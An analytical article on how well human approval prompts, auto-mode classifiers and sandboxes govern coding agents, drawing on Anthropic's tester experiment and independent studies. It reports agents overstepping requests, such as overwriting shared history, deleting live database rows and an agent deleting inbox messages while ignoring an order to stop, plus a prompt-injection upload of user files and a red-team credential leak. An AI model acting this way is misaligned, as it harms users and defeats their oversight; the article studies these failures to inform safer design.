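Anthropic published the largest test of approval prompts in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode's classifier would have blocked the same commands.

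| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed.

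Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may instead have been the ones who approved everything quickly. That is possible if the researchers did not choose the moment of the swap at random, and Anthropic does not say whether they did.

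Developers would probably refuse a destructive command more often when protecting their own work. The testers worked in an artificial codebase, so the command threatened nothing they owned, and they may not have known the project well enough to see that the command didn't belong. However, they may also have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them.

The study also comes from a single vendor, which used it to justify a change to its own product. Anthropic does not report how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only ten, the 89% reflects how the classifier handled ten commands, not 1,053. Anthropic also does not report how often testers refused harmless prompts, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Willison adds that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

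Even so, low stakes alone can't easily explain such a large gap. If people working on their own projects refused three times as often as the testers, they would catch 41% of the commands, still less than half the share the classifier caught.

### Approval as shipped and as used

Anthropic's usage data suggest that inattention is common outside the experiment too. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in an earlier post, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

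The approval rate is weak evidence on its own, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. In the internal Codex example that Trębacz and colleagues give, the automated reviewer, which does not get tired, approved 713 of 720 requests (99%). Users may also reject a plan for reasons other than security, such as wanting a different design.

The settings people choose are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed everything in a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python command can do almost anything. The article is unclear about whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, 48% had allowed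 almost any command. If they are shares of those with a rule, about 24% of all users had. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues also found that "a sizable minority" of staff allowed every command beginning with "python".

In addition, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks altogether.

A survey coder working in June would have recorded Claude Code as "approval on by default", which was correct for the product as shipped. But 25 out of 100 sessions would have started without approvals. If broad rules were as common in the other 75 as among users in general, another 18 to 36 would have had a rule that allowed almost any command. In the remaining 39 to 57, the user still had to approve commands of every kind. This estimate is rough, because heavy users start more sessions and may have looser settings, but it suggests that the recorded default applied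 in only about half of sessions.

That entry is now out of date because interactive sessions start in auto mode. The user still controls the riskier choices. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings file cannot switch a session into auto mode or into the mode that skips checks.

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

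These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the systems flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions but 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. The same percentages would then mean 63 harmful sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and 72 per 100,000 in auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, and people with riskier projects may have preferred to approve actions themselves. The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment.

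### Independent studies of permission decisions

Researchers with no product to sell have found similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through all the requests.

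Three quarters of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as lasting preferences. A tool that learned from these approvals might start to allow actions that a tired user had approved without reading the requests.

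Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem much less likely to approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The type most commonly approved without close review was using the internet or connected services (36%), and the least common was reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

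Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This does not show that knowledge makes people careless, since people who approve freely may run into more problems. But it also does not support the idea that warning developers about incidents is enough. Developers who inspected the agent's changes line by line were less likely to skip close review for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

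Both surveys relied on what volunteers said about themselves. Respondents probably overstate how careful they are, so the true rates of inattention may be higher than reported.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, directly observed the decisions of 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Each participant in the experiment used one of three permission systems.

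| Permission system | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model reviews actions and asks the user about some | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User sets four rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each rule, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions still led to prompts they might have avoided. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked.

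In the group with a reviewing model, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, yet participants approved 46% of the resulting prompts. The model made each decision only once, so its true miss rate could be as high as 35%.

Some of those approvals were sensible. Of the 44 people in that group, 37 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. It had not been asked to do this, but many travellers would welcome the call. People may approve an unrequested action because they have changed their minds about what they want, rather than because they weren't paying attention.

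Yan's participants blocked far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They saw at most 18 prompts, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, which gave people a reason to stay alert. Clearer and rarer prompts may therefore work much better than frequent requests to approve shell commands. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much each feature helped. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the group with rules, so the groups being compared were not fully randomized.

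### Why one classifier has several error rates

Anthropic had published three error rates for auto mode's classifier before the tester experiment. The differences in what each test contained explain why those rates look inconsistent with the 89%.

| Test material | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| Real actions that overstepped the user's request | 52 | 17% missed |
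| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands shown to the testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |

The 0.4% false positive rate measures how often the classifier gets in the way, not how much danger it catches.

The 52 overstepping actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The agent was trying to complete its task and went too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of proposed changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history. The testers saw commands that were plainly dangerous and probably had little to do with their task, so consent was easier to judge.

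The 17% is also imprecise because it represents nine misses in only 52 cases. A standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 11% falls within that range, so the two figures might differ by chance even if the tests were equally hard. They may also describe different versions of the classifier, which Anthropic changed between the two publications.

Anthropic could have caught more overstepping actions by accepting more interruptions. The classifier's quick first stage missed 6.6% of the overstepping actions but flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, or about 850 in 10,000. The slower second stage reduced those false alarms to about 40 in 10,000 but let more of the overstepping actions through. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

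Even with a low false positive rate, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of actions in a session. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce a block in 10% of sessions if each session contained about 26 actions, so the Gusto figure does not show that the classifier stopped anything dangerous.

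### Sandboxes, rules files and command lists

A sandbox reduces the number of decisions people have to make. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) claims that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The post does not give the number of users or the length of the period, and Anthropic's engineers may not work like its customers. The figure also counts only interruptions, so it does not show whether sandboxing reduced harm.

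If the figure holds elsewhere, a session with 50 prompts would have 8 instead. Users might then stay as alert as the testers were early in a session, but even at their most alert, the testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. The sandbox's greater benefit is that its limits apply even when the user is inattentive.

How well those limits protect users depends on how well they are set. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack on Cowork, the company's general-purpose agent. Planted instructions made Cowork upload a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox let the upload through because Cowork needs to connect to Anthropic to work. Anthropic has since restricted that connection to the user's own session.

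A rules file is much weaker, because it works only if the model complies. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and ignored an order to stop. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, and a rules file can still prevent ordinary misunderstandings.

Software could translate such prose into rules that a program enforces, but doing so reliably is difficult. Wang and colleagues cite a research system called AgentSpec, whose automatically generated rules covered about 71% of the necessary restrictions. A user who trusted these rules would not know that the remaining restrictions were missing.

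Enforcing a badly written rule mechanically does not make it effective either. Most of the 1,709 published deny lists in the study that Rashidi cites were fragile.

### Is human judgement indispensable?

Wang and colleagues base their case for human judgement partly on adoption counts and partly on the claim that people express what they want more reliably than a model can infer it. For example, a program can check exactly whether a file is in a folder the user has allowed, while a model's judgement about whether reading a system's list of accounts helps to fix a bug is a guess. They also concede that current approval prompts work badly and turn users into "OK-button machines".

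The tester experiment is the best evidence against approval prompts, because 86% of the testers did not apply what they knew when the prompt appeared. Yan's results show that the alternatives have similar problems. Participants with well-timed prompts still approved almost half of the unrequested actions, and participants who could decide in advance mostly put off the decision.

Users can also introduce an attack themselves. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like routine work. The agent sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts with that prompt. Anthropic concludes that checks based on the user's intent cannot help when the harmful instruction comes from the user, and that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

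Wang and colleagues can fairly reply that the experiment tested people at the task they do worst, which is spotting one bad command in a long series of routine ones. People seem to do better with questions about the work itself. Claude Code users reject many plans. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues stepped in most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and much less often because it was about to run a risky command (34%). According to Anthropic, experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works.

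Products give users few ways to apply this kind of judgement. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Poor results with today's prompts therefore do not show that every form of human involvement would fail.

Most of the classifier's mistakes are in deciding what the user consented to. This also supports Wang and colleagues, who predicted that a model would struggle with that decision.

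There is strong evidence against relying on people to check individual commands, but only weak evidence against asking them what they want. Even auto mode depends on the user's words to judge whether an action is authorised. It is still disputed what an agent should do when those words are ambiguous. If Yan's reviewing model had blocked every action it flagged, it would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, but also the call to the airport that most people wanted and three actions that the task required.

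Refusing an action is safer when a mistake would be permanent, but asking the user is better when a wrong refusal would cause significant problems and the user can understand the question. When either error would cause significant problems, as with high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises customers to review the changes themselves.
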